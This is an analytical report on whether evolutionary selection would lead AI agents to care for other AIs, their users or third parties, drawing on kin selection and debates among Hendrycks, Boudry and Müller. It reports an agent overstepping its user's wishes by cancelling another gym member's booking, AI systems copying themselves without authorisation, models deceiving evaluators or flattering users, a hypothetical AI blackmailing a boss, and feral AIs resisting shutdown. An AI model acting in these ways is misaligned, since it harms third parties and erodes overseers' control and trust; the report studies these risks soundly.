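# The reach of evolved care: would selected AI agents favor their own kind, their user or group, or society at large?

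## What evolved care is and what the dispute is about

Animals and people often give something up to help others, and evolutionary biology explains much of this help by the fact that it goes to relatives, partners who can return it, or members of the same group. In this report, care means a disposition to give something up in order to benefit another. The idea that machines might evolve too dates back at least to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler published "Darwin among the Machines". It has become more practical now that companies release AI models in families, build each version on the last, and watch customers keep some and abandon others. If this process amounts to evolution, care in AI models might have the same limits as evolved care in animals and people. Selection here means that some variants spread or last better than others because of how they behave.

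Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, had set up an AI agent (a program that pursues a goal through many steps, using other software as it goes) to book gym classes that filled quickly. According to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026), the agent found that the gym's booking system hardly checked who had permission to do what. When Bird, fourth on a waiting list, asked whether he could move up, the agent tested whether it could cancel another member's place and removed the person at the top. Bird had not asked for that. He told the agent to undo it, but it could not. ASD (2026), Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, cited the case as an example of an agent doing what its user asked in a way the user never approved.

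The agent ran on Anthropic's model Claude, and a trained habit of finishing tasks would explain this behavior. Nothing suggests that evolution produced it. But suppose that users keep the agents that get them into the class and drop the ones that truthfully report that the list is full. Bird's satisfaction would then help the agent survive, while the stranger's loss would matter to its survival only if the stranger complained or the gym started blocking such agents. Under those conditions, an agent that left the list alone would lower its own chance of survival for someone else's benefit, which is care in the sense above. The question is what selection would do to that care.

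### Costs, benefits and motives

Biologists measure gains and losses in number of offspring. The nearest counterpart for AI systems is the number of copies, meaning the instances people run and the later versions that inherit the same policy. Instances or versions that share an inherited policy, such as those in a model family, form a lineage.

Counting this way leaves motives out. A mother who feeds her child may act only from love. The disposition to love one's children spread because children tend to inherit it, but that history does not make her love a disguised calculation. Harmful behavior can also spread without a matching motive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mothers then mate again sooner. The lions need not intend that result. Likewise, an AI lineage could spread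 by favoring its own kind without any instance intending to or feeling anything.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behavior that propagates the actor's own information, including nepotism, so a lioness who goes hungry for her cubs is both selfish in his sense and caring in the sense used above. His prediction of selfish AIs therefore leaves room for AIs that are generous to one another.

### Hamilton's rule

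The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the basic condition for the evolution of costly help in 1964. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, give it in its usual form: a gene for helping should become more common if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient, and r the relatedness between them. (Hendrycks prints the condition backwards, with the cost-benefit ratio greater than relatedness, though his argument relies on the correct version.)

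Suppose that an act of help leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the recipient with three more. Between full siblings r is 1/2, so rb is 1.5, which exceeds the helper's loss of 1, and selection favors the help. Between first cousins r is 1/8 and rb is 0.375, so a disposition to help cousins would die out unless the benefit exceeded eight offspring. For a stranger r is about zero, and no benefit is large enough. J. B. S. Haldane, who had worked on the mathematics of kin selection in the 1930s, joked that he would willingly die for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which rb exactly equals the loss.

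Why zero for a stranger, when any two humans have nearly all their DNA in common? Because selection is a contest between variants, and help can only make the helping trait more common if it lands on carriers of the trait more often than chance would have it. Let p be the share of the population that carries the trait, and q the probability that the recipient does. One act of help changes the expected number of offspring born to carriers by qb − c, and the number born to the whole population by b − c. The trait gains ground only if carriers receive more than their existing share of the total, that is, if

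qb − c > p(b − c).

Collecting terms gives

[(q − p) / (1 − p)] × b > c,

and the fraction in square brackets is r.

Suppose 60% of a population carries the trait. A carrier's full sibling has it with probability 80% (the 60% chance that anyone has, plus half of the remaining 40%), so r = (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 1/2. A person picked at random has it with probability 60%, so r = 0, even though the help will reach a fellow carrier more often than not. Non-carriers receive their proportionate share of the help and give none. r is negative for a recipient who is less likely than average to carry the trait.

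For AI systems, r depends heavily on which population is used to calculate the average. Two instances of one model have identical weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, but r between them is still zero if every AI in the competition runs that model. If the model competes against rival model families, r between its instances rises toward 1. Taylor-Davies and colleagues simulated agents that pass a slightly mutated copy of their network weights to their offspring, and took r between parent and offspring to be just under 1, compared with 1/2 in animals that reproduce sexually. Their figure reflects how similar the two networks are. Measured against the population average, it would shrink as the descendants of one ancestor took over.

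A human carries no copy of an AI's policy, so kin selection does not favor an AI lineage for helping humans. Something else would have to take the place of relatedness (r), and Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, propose how accurately humans reward the AIs that helped them.

### Reciprocity and groups

Biologists also explain help between non-relatives through direct reciprocity, in which the recipient later returns the help. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group-mates that failed to feed that night, and a donor may need the same favor on another night. Such help benefits the donor if the value of the return favor, multiplied by the chance of getting it, exceeds what the donor gives up. This kind of care therefore extends to those whom the helper will meet again and who have something to give. Hendrycks remarks that people are rarely cooperative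 toward ravens because they have no such relationship with them.

Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. A shopkeeper who returns a tourist's lost wallet may never see the tourist again, but neighbors hear about it and bring their business. This kind of care extends only as far as news of the helper's behavior spreads. It can include people who can never return the favor, as long as someone who can reward the helper hears about it.

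Group selection is the idea that helping can spread because groups with more helpers outcompete other groups, even though helpers have fewer offspring than the free riders in their own group. Darwin imagined a tribe that defeated most others because its members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good. A simple example shows how helping can spread this way. Two groups have 100 members each, one with 80 helpers and the other with 20. Everyone starts with one offspring, each helper gives up half an offspring, and everyone in a group gains two offspring multiplied by the group's share of helpers. After one generation, helpers have fallen from 80% to about 76% of the first group and from 20% to about 14% of the second. But the first group has grown to 220 and the second only to 130, so helpers have risen from 50% to about 53% of the two groups combined. The gain lasts only while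 the groups keep differing in their share of helpers, because that share keeps falling within each group.

Biologists have long disagreed about whether this is a separate force or another way of doing Hamilton's calculation. In the example, a helper's group-mate is a helper with probability 0.68, against 0.5 in the whole population, which makes r equal to 0.36. Each helper contributes a total of b = 2 to its group, so rb is 0.72, which exceeds the cost of 0.5, and Hamilton's rule gives the same result. When Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson argued in 2010 that kin selection was not enough, 137 biologists signed a reply accusing them of misunderstanding the theory. For the reach of care, the choice of calculation matters less than where care stops, which on this account is the edge of the group. Hendrycks cites chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack outsiders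 without mercy, though whether generosity inside a group needs enemies outside it is a separate question.

### What does the selecting in AI

Hendrycks uses the geneticist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants propagate faster than others. AI systems easily meet these conditions, but that isn't enough to predict what selection will favor, because people use the word "selection" for at least four processes in AI that reward different things.

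The most literal cases are evolutionary algorithms, in which a program generates variants of a piece of software, scores them, and builds on the best. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives the examples of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which improve solutions to a problem, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code and keep the successful changes for later generations. Variants that score well spread, and usually a person chose how to score them.

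Developers also choose among models, releasing one candidate, shelving others, and building the next version from the one they kept. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) extends this to AIs that write their own successors. In the paper's model, people don't control which descendant programs an AI proposes, but as long as they control the computers, they determine fitness by deciding which of those programs to run.

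Users and markets also select among AI models. Hendrycks compares the models to web browsers. Internet Explorer lost users as pages broke in it, Chrome gained them, and Microsoft's replacement browser runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Being useful to the user helps a product spread, and Hendrycks notes that only appearing useful does too. Neither depends on how the product treats anyone else, and Bird's agent would do well under this selection whatever happened to the person at the top of the list.

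AI systems can copy themselves without any customer wanting the copies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computer. They add that this behavior is not yet a product of evolution. But if such copies varied, and the variants differed in how well they spread, selection would follow without anyone choosing among them.

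Gradient training, the usual way to make a model, is none of these. A training program runs a model on examples, measures how far the output falls short or how much reward it earned, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have done better, and repeats. No variants compete to be copied, so Hamilton's rule does not constrain the result. Trainers can instill consideration for strangers by rewarding it, to the extent that their reward measures it, even if the same trait would lose in a competition to be copied. A model trained on human writing can also pick up human favoritism without having evolved it.

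In practice the two are mixed, because training shapes the variants and developers and customers then choose among them. Lo and Zhao call evolution Lamarckian when individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, and Darwinian when inherited behavior stays fixed and only the mix of variants changes. The Darwinian process can take arbitrarily long if the best behavior starts out rare, because its few carriers have to multiply first. Taylor-Davies and colleagues kept each agent's weights constant throughout its life, so any change in behavior across their simulated population had to come from selection. No commercial model separates selection from training this way, so favoritism in one is weak evidence about what selection does.

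### Breeders, ecosystems and three predictions

Evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels sort these processes by how much control humans have. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define breeder scenarios as those in which humans impose the fitness criteria and control reproduction. In ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Evolutionary algorithms and developers' choices fall under breeder scenarios for now, and uncontrolled copying falls under ecosystem scenarios.

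Markets are harder to classify as domestication or blind natural selection, because people choose each purchase but no one sets the criterion that results from all the purchases together. Hendrycks treats market competition as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that selection by foresighted buyers and engineers is closer to domestication than to blind natural selection. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find this distinction useful but doubt that regulators can use it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

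Much of the disagreement over whom selected AIs would care for is about which of these scenarios to expect. Hendrycks predicts that they would favor one another, because other AIs would be their kin, useful partners and group, and in the long run humans would be none of these. Boudry and Friederich hold that selection under human control can favor docility and obedience toward whoever does the selecting, as domestication has done in animals. They share Hendrycks's fears only for AIs that escape that control. A more hopeful view, which Hendrycks describes in order to question, draws on Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle*. In this view, human concern began with family and tribe and widened to include strangers, partly through reasoning, and the concern of AIs might widen in the same way.

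## The view that selected AIs would favor other AIs

The prediction that AIs would come to favor one another began as a reply to the argument that evolved AIs might be generous, since altruism is common in nature. In some bacteria that grow in chains, for example, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen, and sterile ants spend their lives working for a queen's offspring. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, examines the mechanisms that biologists use to explain such altruism and asks whom each would lead an AI to help. He argues that they would lead AIs to help one another, and that none would protect humans for long.

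According to this argument, if caring for humans makes an AI even slightly slower, more expensive or less widely available, the AIs built without that care will be the ones that spread. This would happen even if most developers kept building AIs that care.

### Kinship and the reversed inequality

Hendrycks reasons that preserving humans would not help AIs propagate their own information, because humans and AIs are too different. AIs are much more alike, so kin selection would make them nepotistic toward one another. But he prints Hamilton's rule backwards. The correct condition, after dividing both sides by b, is

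c/b < r.

The printed version reverses the inequality, which changes what the rule predicts. Relatedness between an AI and a human is about zero, so under the printed version any help that reduced the AI's own fitness would qualify, and AIs would evolve to sacrifice themselves for people. Between exact copies, with r = 1, help would qualify only if it reduced the helper's fitness by more than it raised the recipient's. With the inequality corrected, no help to humans that reduces the AI's fitness meets the condition. This is what Hendrycks concludes, so the error is a slip that doesn't affect his claim about humans.

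A bigger problem is that he judges relatedness by overall resemblance, which is not what Hamilton's r measures. He remarks that humans are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that nobody would want AIs to treat people as people treat cows. Two human strangers share nearly all their DNA, yet their r is about zero. Two AIs might likewise have the same architecture, speak the same languages and have learned from the same internet without being related in Hamilton's sense.

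The argument that AIs would favor each other because they resemble each other therefore needs two more premises. AIs that resemble each other must also tend to share the heritable disposition to help, and the help must benefit carriers of that disposition more than it benefits their competitors. The second premise rests on a point the biologist George Williams made in 1966. *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* explains that selection depends on doing better than others nearby, however well or badly everyone is doing in absolute terms.

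### Copies, versions and rivals

Hendrycks's argument is strongest for exact copies. In the formula for r, (q − p)/(1 − p), q is 1 for a copy of the helper, so r is 1 as long as some competitors lack the disposition to help. Selection then favors any help that benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. Hendrycks compares this to a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder, which helps preserve the information she shares with her hive.

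Even so, copies can compete with one another. Suppose a company has a fixed budget for 1,000 instances of a model. If one instance gives up computing time to help another copy, the help can only gain that copy a place that a third copy would have had, so the lineage bears the loss and gains nothing. If the company instead divides its budget between this model and a rival model according to results, the same help can gain the lineage places that would have gone to the rival.

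Two copies of an AI might act on opposite sides of a sale, one for the buyer and one for the seller. If the seller's agent cuts the price by $100, the buyer gains exactly what the seller loses. The AI's lineage benefits only if the pleased customer brings it more business than the disappointed one takes away, and there is no general reason to expect that. The lineage would do better if both agents told their users they had got an excellent deal and neither user checked. Kinship between copies is therefore most dangerous where people are poor judges of the result. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* proves the related result that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, evolution selects for both.

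For successive versions of one model, r depends on how likely a successor is to inherit the disposition to favor its own lineage. Suppose 30% of competing AIs have this disposition and a model's successor has a 90% chance of inheriting it. Then r = (0.9 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.86, and an old version that grades candidates to replace it could benefit its lineage by grading its own successor generously. If the developer has trained the favoritism out of most successors, so that the chance is only 10%, r falls to about −0.29. The generous grade would then help a model that has the same brand name but is less likely than the average competitor to share the disposition.

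AIs that design their own successors could break the link without any developer intervening. According to the same mathematical paper, such an AI may have little in common with its descendants after a single generation. The paper uses the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts: how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success, and how much it changes between parent and offspring. Suppose half of all AIs favor their lineage, and each of these leaves 1.2 successors for every one that another AI leaves. Selection alone would raise their share from 50% to about 54.5%. But if one in five of their successors loses the disposition, and no other AI acquires it, the share drops to about 44%. Roughly 92% of their successors would have to keep the disposition for the share to stay at 50%. Exact copies would all keep it, so nepotism is more likely to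 evolve through copying than through redesign.

The argument from kinship mostly fails between rival models. Imagine four model families of equal size, only one of which is disposed to help other AIs. Its relatedness, r, to a member of another family is (0 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or −1/3. Helping that member leaves the giver worse off and strengthens a competitor. On kin selection alone, an AI lineage would lose less by making the same sacrifice for a human, because humans don't compete with it to be copied. Hendrycks comes close to conceding this in an appendix, where he writes that an agent may do better to compete with another whose information is dissimilar. Elsewhere he warns that evolution could leave AIs in perpetual conflict.

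Kinship could cross company lines through borrowed weights. AI developers can attach adapters, small sets of extra weights, to different models, and can merge the weights of several models into one. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare such borrowing to bacteria picking up resistance genes from other lineages. If an adapter spread a disposition to help, the models carrying it could belong to rival families and still have a high r. But these carriers would need a way to recognize one another. A general preference for AI-written text, which some current models show in tests, wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't distinguish carriers from other AIs.

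### What humans have to offer

Reciprocity doesn't depend on kinship, so it could lead unrelated, rival AIs to cooperate. Hendrycks expects this to happen, and expects humans to be left out. An AI about as capable as a person has reason to trade favors with people. But once AIs are far more capable, he argues, they would gain too little from human help to make it worth returning, while they would still have plenty to offer one another. He supposes for illustration that an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, which would give it more than eleven days of thought for every second of human thought. Even waiting for a human partner would then take up a lot of the AI's time.

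But people could be less capable than AIs and still be useful to them. Someone with no useful ideas can still own a data center, and as long as people decide which programs get computing time, they control something that every AI lineage needs. Hendrycks recognizes this possibility and suggests making AIs' propagation depend on humans. He compares this to reef-building corals, which shelter algae and receive up to 90% of the organic material that the algae make by photosynthesis. He doubts that the arrangement would last, because a lineage that found a way to do without humans would no longer have to spend resources on them.

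If that is right, the time to worry about is when humans lose control of what AIs need in order to be copied, which may not be when AIs start to outperform humans. Reciprocity also depends on what a partner can trade, whether the partner is a human or an AI, so an outdated model with nothing to trade would be in the same position as a human with nothing to trade.

### Who belongs to the group

Hendrycks describes group selection as producing kindness within groups and viciousness between them. He argues that a group lasts only if no part of it would do better by breaking away, so AIs would leave humans behind unless humans added value. AI groups might also be much larger than human ones. He estimates that a human brain can handle 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, and thinks AIs could maintain thousands or even millions. He also thinks AIs would probably see one another as members of their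 group.

Group selection acts on individuals that prosper or fail together, and such a group need not consist only of AIs. A bank's agents and employees both do well when the bank does, while those at a competing bank lose. If competing firms are the groups, the theory predicts agents that are generous to their own firm's people and software and hostile to both at rival firms. Hendrycks's worry still partly holds, because humans would keep their place in such a group only while they made it more competitive.

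If all AIs formed a single group, there would also be no other groups for it to outgrow, so nothing would offset the advantage that free riders have over helpers. A conflict with humans, for example over whether people may shut AIs down, could give AIs a common interest, but an AI that let others take the risks would get the same benefits.

### Evolution without a breeder

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give a similar warning that doesn't rely on AIs' kinship with one another. In their April 2026 paper, they examine what would make AI "evolvable". The basic requirements are much the same as Lewontin's conditions. The Brighter Side of News reports that the three regard selfish behavior as the default once these requirements are combined in an open ecosystem. They also identify two thresholds that AI had not crossed, since people still maintained the systems and deployment policies still limited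 open-ended evolution. They held at the time that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. By July, in their reply to the philosopher Maarten Boudry, Müller and colleagues cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves.

They don't think careful companies would be enough to prevent this. In passages that Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they point to open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and modify cheaply. A firm may select for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement or for evading filters, and attackers for offensive capability. Incomplete containment also selects for the AIs best able to get around it, just as antibiotics have bred resistant bacteria. Boudry replies that selection by many human users is still domestication.

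The three expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation in an ecosystem, even in very simple systems, according to the abstract on The Living Library. One of their examples is Tierra, a virtual computer that Thomas Ray built more than thirty years ago, in which self-replicating programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray reports that parasites evolved, then programs immune to them, then parasites that got around the immunity. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

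All of these programs descended from a single ancestor, and their victims were other programs. Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce exploitation without anyone intending it, but if anything it counts against the view that artificial agents would side with one another. It doesn't rule out nepotism among more capable AIs, because the programs were far simpler than a language model and may have had little ability to direct help toward relatives.

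Humans could suffer badly even without loyalty among AIs. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that AIs and humans depend on common resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert some that people need to survive. Such a system would not need great intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having a brain. The statement concludes that central human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". The paper's more specific proposals include requiring human approval before an AI can deploy or host itself, and keeping records of where adapters and merged models came from.

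### What Hendrycks finds more promising

Hendrycks has more hope for incentives, consciences and institutions, though he thinks each has flaws. Incentives mean rewarding good behavior during training, which can backfire. He gives the example of a dog in Paris that received a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine and was later found pushing children in. An artificial conscience would be a separate module that blocks immoral actions before the agent takes them, even when nobody is watching. Institutions would include government regulation and what he calls an AI Leviathan, a coalition of AIs that would act, with human help, against any AI that exploits others.

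The Leviathan depends on the cooperation among AIs that he fears, and he admits that collusion against humans would be catastrophic. He thinks a coalition of AIs with different goals would be less risky than one powerful AI. Relatedness is a reason to draw its members from competing lineages as well. If an AI reported a copy's misconduct, their shared lineage could lose customers, whereas a rival that reported it could gain them. Rivals could still agree to overlook each other's offenses, so people would need to offer an AI more for reporting an offense than the others would gain from its silence.

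## The view that selected AIs would favor whoever selects them

If people decide which AIs to copy, AIs that please people should spread, and those that harm people to help one another should die out. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make roughly this argument in reply to Hendrycks. They compare AI evolution to dog breeding, in which a dog that bites its owner is rarely bred. Such breeding could make AIs attentive and obedient to the breeder, but it gives them no particular reason to care about anyone else.

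### Domestication and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but they object that Hendrycks moves between two meanings of the term. To show that AIs undergo natural selection, he uses the minimal meaning, which covers bred animals such as poodles as well as wild ones such as wolves. But his reasons for expecting selfishness come from evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. In an appendix, Hendrycks explains that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution occurs either way, but that the kind of selection greatly affects what evolves.

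They describe the difference with a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations on several scales from marginally to fully Darwinian. One scale is the accuracy of copying, which has to be high but not perfect. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they spread without changing. Another is whether small changes usually have small effects on success, so that a population can improve step by step. It also matters whether individuals succeed through their own traits or through luck, and whether specialized cells handle reproduction, as in animals. Finally, animals inherit almost all their genes from their parents, while AI developers take ideas from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent.

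For Boudry and Friederich, the most important scale is how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers can direct variation by making changes they expect to work, and they can direct selection by choosing what to keep. Directing selection matters more, because a breeder who picks among random variants still gets what they want. This scale also bears most directly on the reach of care, because it affects whom the result will serve, while the others mainly affect how much selection can build.

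Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems domesticated so far, because GPT-4 did not give rise to GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing in the wild. They don't think competition between companies changes this. They point out that competition made flying safer because passengers wanted safety. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline.

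This example is less reassuring for strangers than for customers. Airline passengers pay for the flight and are the people most likely to die in a crash, so their purchases reward care for passengers. But the gym member whom Bird's agent removed from the waiting list had bought nothing from the agent's developer. Nuclear power, Boudry and Friederich's other example, is closer to the gym member's case, because an accident can harm people who never chose the plant or its electricity. Nuclear power did become very safe, but strict regulation is a more likely reason than customers' choices.

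Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks in one case, where AIs "go feral" and copy themselves without human supervision, competing for computing time and money over many generations. In that case they expect selfish AIs that resist being switched off. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have returned to living wild, notes that domestication is not always a one-way process. But Boudry and Friederich add that highly intelligent AIs outside human control might plan their own development, which would be neither domestication nor blind selection. Whom those AIs favored would then depend on what they already valued, and evolutionary theory is little help in predicting that.

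### The exchange over control

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeders selected animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them, whereas developers will select AIs for cognitive ability, which could help the AIs deceive people and escape control.

In July 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published Boudry's response, *Domesticated, not feral*, a short version of a longer essay. In the longer essay, Boudry points to chess programs, which people have selected for playing strength for decades. The programs now far surpass any grandmaster and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it has no means of escaping, however strong it becomes. Chess programs therefore provide little evidence about agents that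 can run code, send email and spend money.

Müller and colleagues replied in the same journal that people will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behavior, and that such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. The arithmetic supports this. An AI that fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without a failure, but would fail about 100 times over a million real tasks. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also went by outward behavior, for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a badly bred dog can bite only the people near it, while every copy of an AI has the same fault. Breeders also have to see the behavior they are judging, and an owner who watches a dog only with the family learns little about how it treats the mail carrier.

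Müller and colleagues also argue that deception gives AIs leverage over people, which could eventually help them replicate outside human control, whether the deception evolved or came from training. Boudry replies that a language model in use has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on doing so. He contrasts this with a moth whose genes spread because its wing markings fool predators, even though the moth intends nothing.

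Yet Boudry's own account of domestication includes the missing feedback. If users act as breeders, models that only appear useful will spread too, even if no instance wants to deceive. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness from breeders, so deception can't explain how selfishness began. This is a fair point about scheming AIs, but moth-like deception needs no prior selfishness. Boudry makes a better reply in his essay, that AI companies retrain models when they find them deceiving people. This selects against deception, but only when someone notices it.

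Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no reason to delay action against grave harm. Boudry objects that precaution can do harm too, as when opposition to nuclear energy allowed deaths from fossil-fuel pollution to continue. But he endorses their proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI agents. They disagree mostly about how close such agents are to evolving without supervision, and hardly at all about whom AIs would serve while supervision lasts.

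### Usefulness and flattery

Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, reaches a similar conclusion by considering what technologies are for. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that living things evolved a drive for resources and rank because they had to maintain themselves and compete with others. An AI system produces answers for someone else, and people keep it if the answers are useful. On his account, this process would tend to make the system submissive and sycophantic toward its users, and would not give it a desire to dominate.

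Heylighen treats reinforcement learning, or training by reward, as an automated form of the same selection. Flattery learned from human ratings has not evolved, but selection would also favor it if the raters who enjoy flattery also choose products that flatter them.

Pleasing people is different from benefiting them. Heylighen cites cases in which chatbots encouraged users' unrealistic beliefs and the users became psychotic or killed themselves. A model that contradicted such a user despite the risk of losing their business would be showing care. Flattery that keeps the user coming back is closer to a trade, since the model gives up nothing by it.

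Heylighen thinks the main remaining alignment problem is harm to people other than the user. In his example, a user is about to lose their job, and an AI tries to help by searching for incriminating evidence to blackmail the user's boss with. The AI would not be acting out of ambition or dislike of humans, and the user might be delighted. To prevent such harm, Heylighen trusts guardrails and the moral values that models learn from human writing, which he thinks lead them to give ethical answers by default.

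He may be right about what training instills. But selection for usefulness to the user would work against those values whenever they conflicted with what the user wanted, since a model that refuses to blackmail the boss is less useful to this user than one that agrees. To protect the boss, someone who objects to blackmail would need to influence which AIs survive.

### Whom each selector leaves out

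When users do the selecting, the people most at risk are those who stand in the way of a user's goal, such as the boss or the gym member at the top of the waiting list, and they can include other users of the same product. All of a gym's members might prefer that every agent respect the list, yet each would get into more classes with an agent that didn't. Users choosing individually could therefore end up with agents they would reject as a group. Boudry and Friederich allow for this kind of problem when they say that market competition can produce results nobody intended.

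When a company pays for an AI agent, selection may favor the company's interests over the user's. An airline might renew its contract for a customer-service agent because the agent talks passengers out of refunds. The passengers have no say in whether the airline keeps the agent unless they are angry enough to switch airlines. Workers whose employer buys an AI to monitor them have even less influence. Boudry compares AIs selected for holding users' attention to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He argues that the harm in both cases comes from human intentions, not blind evolution. He may be right about where the blame lies, but the products still harm the people who use them.

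Developers have reason to consider a wider range of people, because they sell to many customers and have to think about lawsuits, regulators and the press. A developer might therefore decide not to release a model that harms strangers, provided the strangers could make trouble for the developer. It has less reason to worry about losses that are too small or too hard to trace for anyone to complain about. For example, a screening tool might slightly lower the scores of thousands of job applicants, none of whom learns why they were turned down. A developer might also prefer a model that recommends the company's products to one that gives users impartial advice.

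A state can select for concern for a wider range of people than any of these. Its liability and safety laws can force companies to consider people who never bought anything from them. But it has weaker reasons to protect foreigners, and sometimes it wants to harm them. Boudry and Friederich note that AI weapons bred to be as lethal as possible would still count as domesticated, because humans would control their reproduction. A government afraid of its own citizens could likewise favor AIs that are good at finding dissidents.

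Boudry argues that AIs are less likely to all become selfish and dominant if they have a variety of selectors, just as breeders took dogs in many directions. This seems reasonable, but it gives third parties little protection, because selectors who otherwise want different things may each want an AI that takes their side.

### What breeders made of dogs

Dogs are a useful test because some breeders wanted an animal that would threaten strangers, while others wanted one that would be calm in a crowd. In University of Washington's *Genes contribute to dog breeds' iconic traits* (2019), one of the researchers behind a large genetic study describes some guard breeds as highly protective and prone to hostility toward strangers. If inherited differences explain this behavior, breeding can produce something close to parochial altruism, which is self-sacrificing help for one's own group combined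 with hostility toward outsiders.

The study, led by Evan MacLean, compared owners' reports on more than 14,000 dogs from 101 breeds with genetic data on the same breeds. The heritability of aggression toward strangers among breeds was 0.68, according to *Genome-Wide Association Studies Reveal Neurological Genes for Dog Herding, Predation, Temperament*, which means that genetic similarity between breeds accounted for about 68% of the variation in their average aggression. For attachment and attention-seeking, the heritability was 0.56. Breeders could therefore probably change both how attached dogs are to their owners and how they treat everyone else.

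These figures describe breeds and are much less informative about individual dogs. *Researchers find some of the genes responsible for differences in behavior* (2019) reports that MacLean's team warned owners not to expect any one dog to behave like its breed's average, and said that environment probably matters a great deal too. The breed figures may even include some effects of rearing. People who want a guard dog tend to buy from a few related breeds and may then encourage the dog to guard, so genetically similar dogs would also be raised in similar ways.

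Morrill, Hekman and colleagues (2022), in *Ancestry-inclusive dog genomics challenges popular breed stereotypes*, surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs, many of mixed breed, and analyzed the DNA of 2,155. Most behaviors had a heritability above 25%, but breed explained only 9% of the variation between individual dogs. *Natural Born Detourers* notes that many readers took this as proof that breeds hardly differ in inherited behavior.

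The two studies are compatible, because averaging the dogs in each breed removes most of the variation between individuals. If breed accounted for 9% of individual variation in aggression toward strangers, and genes for 68% of the difference between breeds, then genetic differences between breeds would explain only about 6% of the variation among individual dogs. Genetic differences within each breed would add to that, but rearing, chance and owners' imperfect reports could still account for much of the variation.

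No reliable figure shows how much of dogs' aggression comes from breeding and how much from rearing. *Genetic and Gene-by-Environment Influences on Aggressiveness in Dogs*, a review of 33 articles, found few estimates of heritability and many problems with how researchers measured aggression. It lists environmental influences such as the mother's effect on her puppies, litter size and the owner's personality.

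Breeders can also change how dogs treat strangers while selecting for something else. Duffy et al. (2008) found that English springer spaniels from show lines, which breeders choose largely for appearance, were more aggressive toward both strangers and their owners than those from field lines. Labrador retrievers did not follow this pattern, and their show lines were less aggressive toward their owners, so breeding for shows does not by itself make dogs aggressive. An AI developer that selected only for test scores might likewise change how its models treat third parties, for better or worse, without knowing it.

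In the opposite case, a well-known Russian experiment, breeders produced one line of tamer silver foxes and another of less tame ones. They chose foxes for the tame line only by temperament, but according to *Self domestication and the evolution of language*, these foxes also became sensitive to human communicative cues. This side effect was a useful social skill, though skill at reading people can be used for manipulation as well as kindness.

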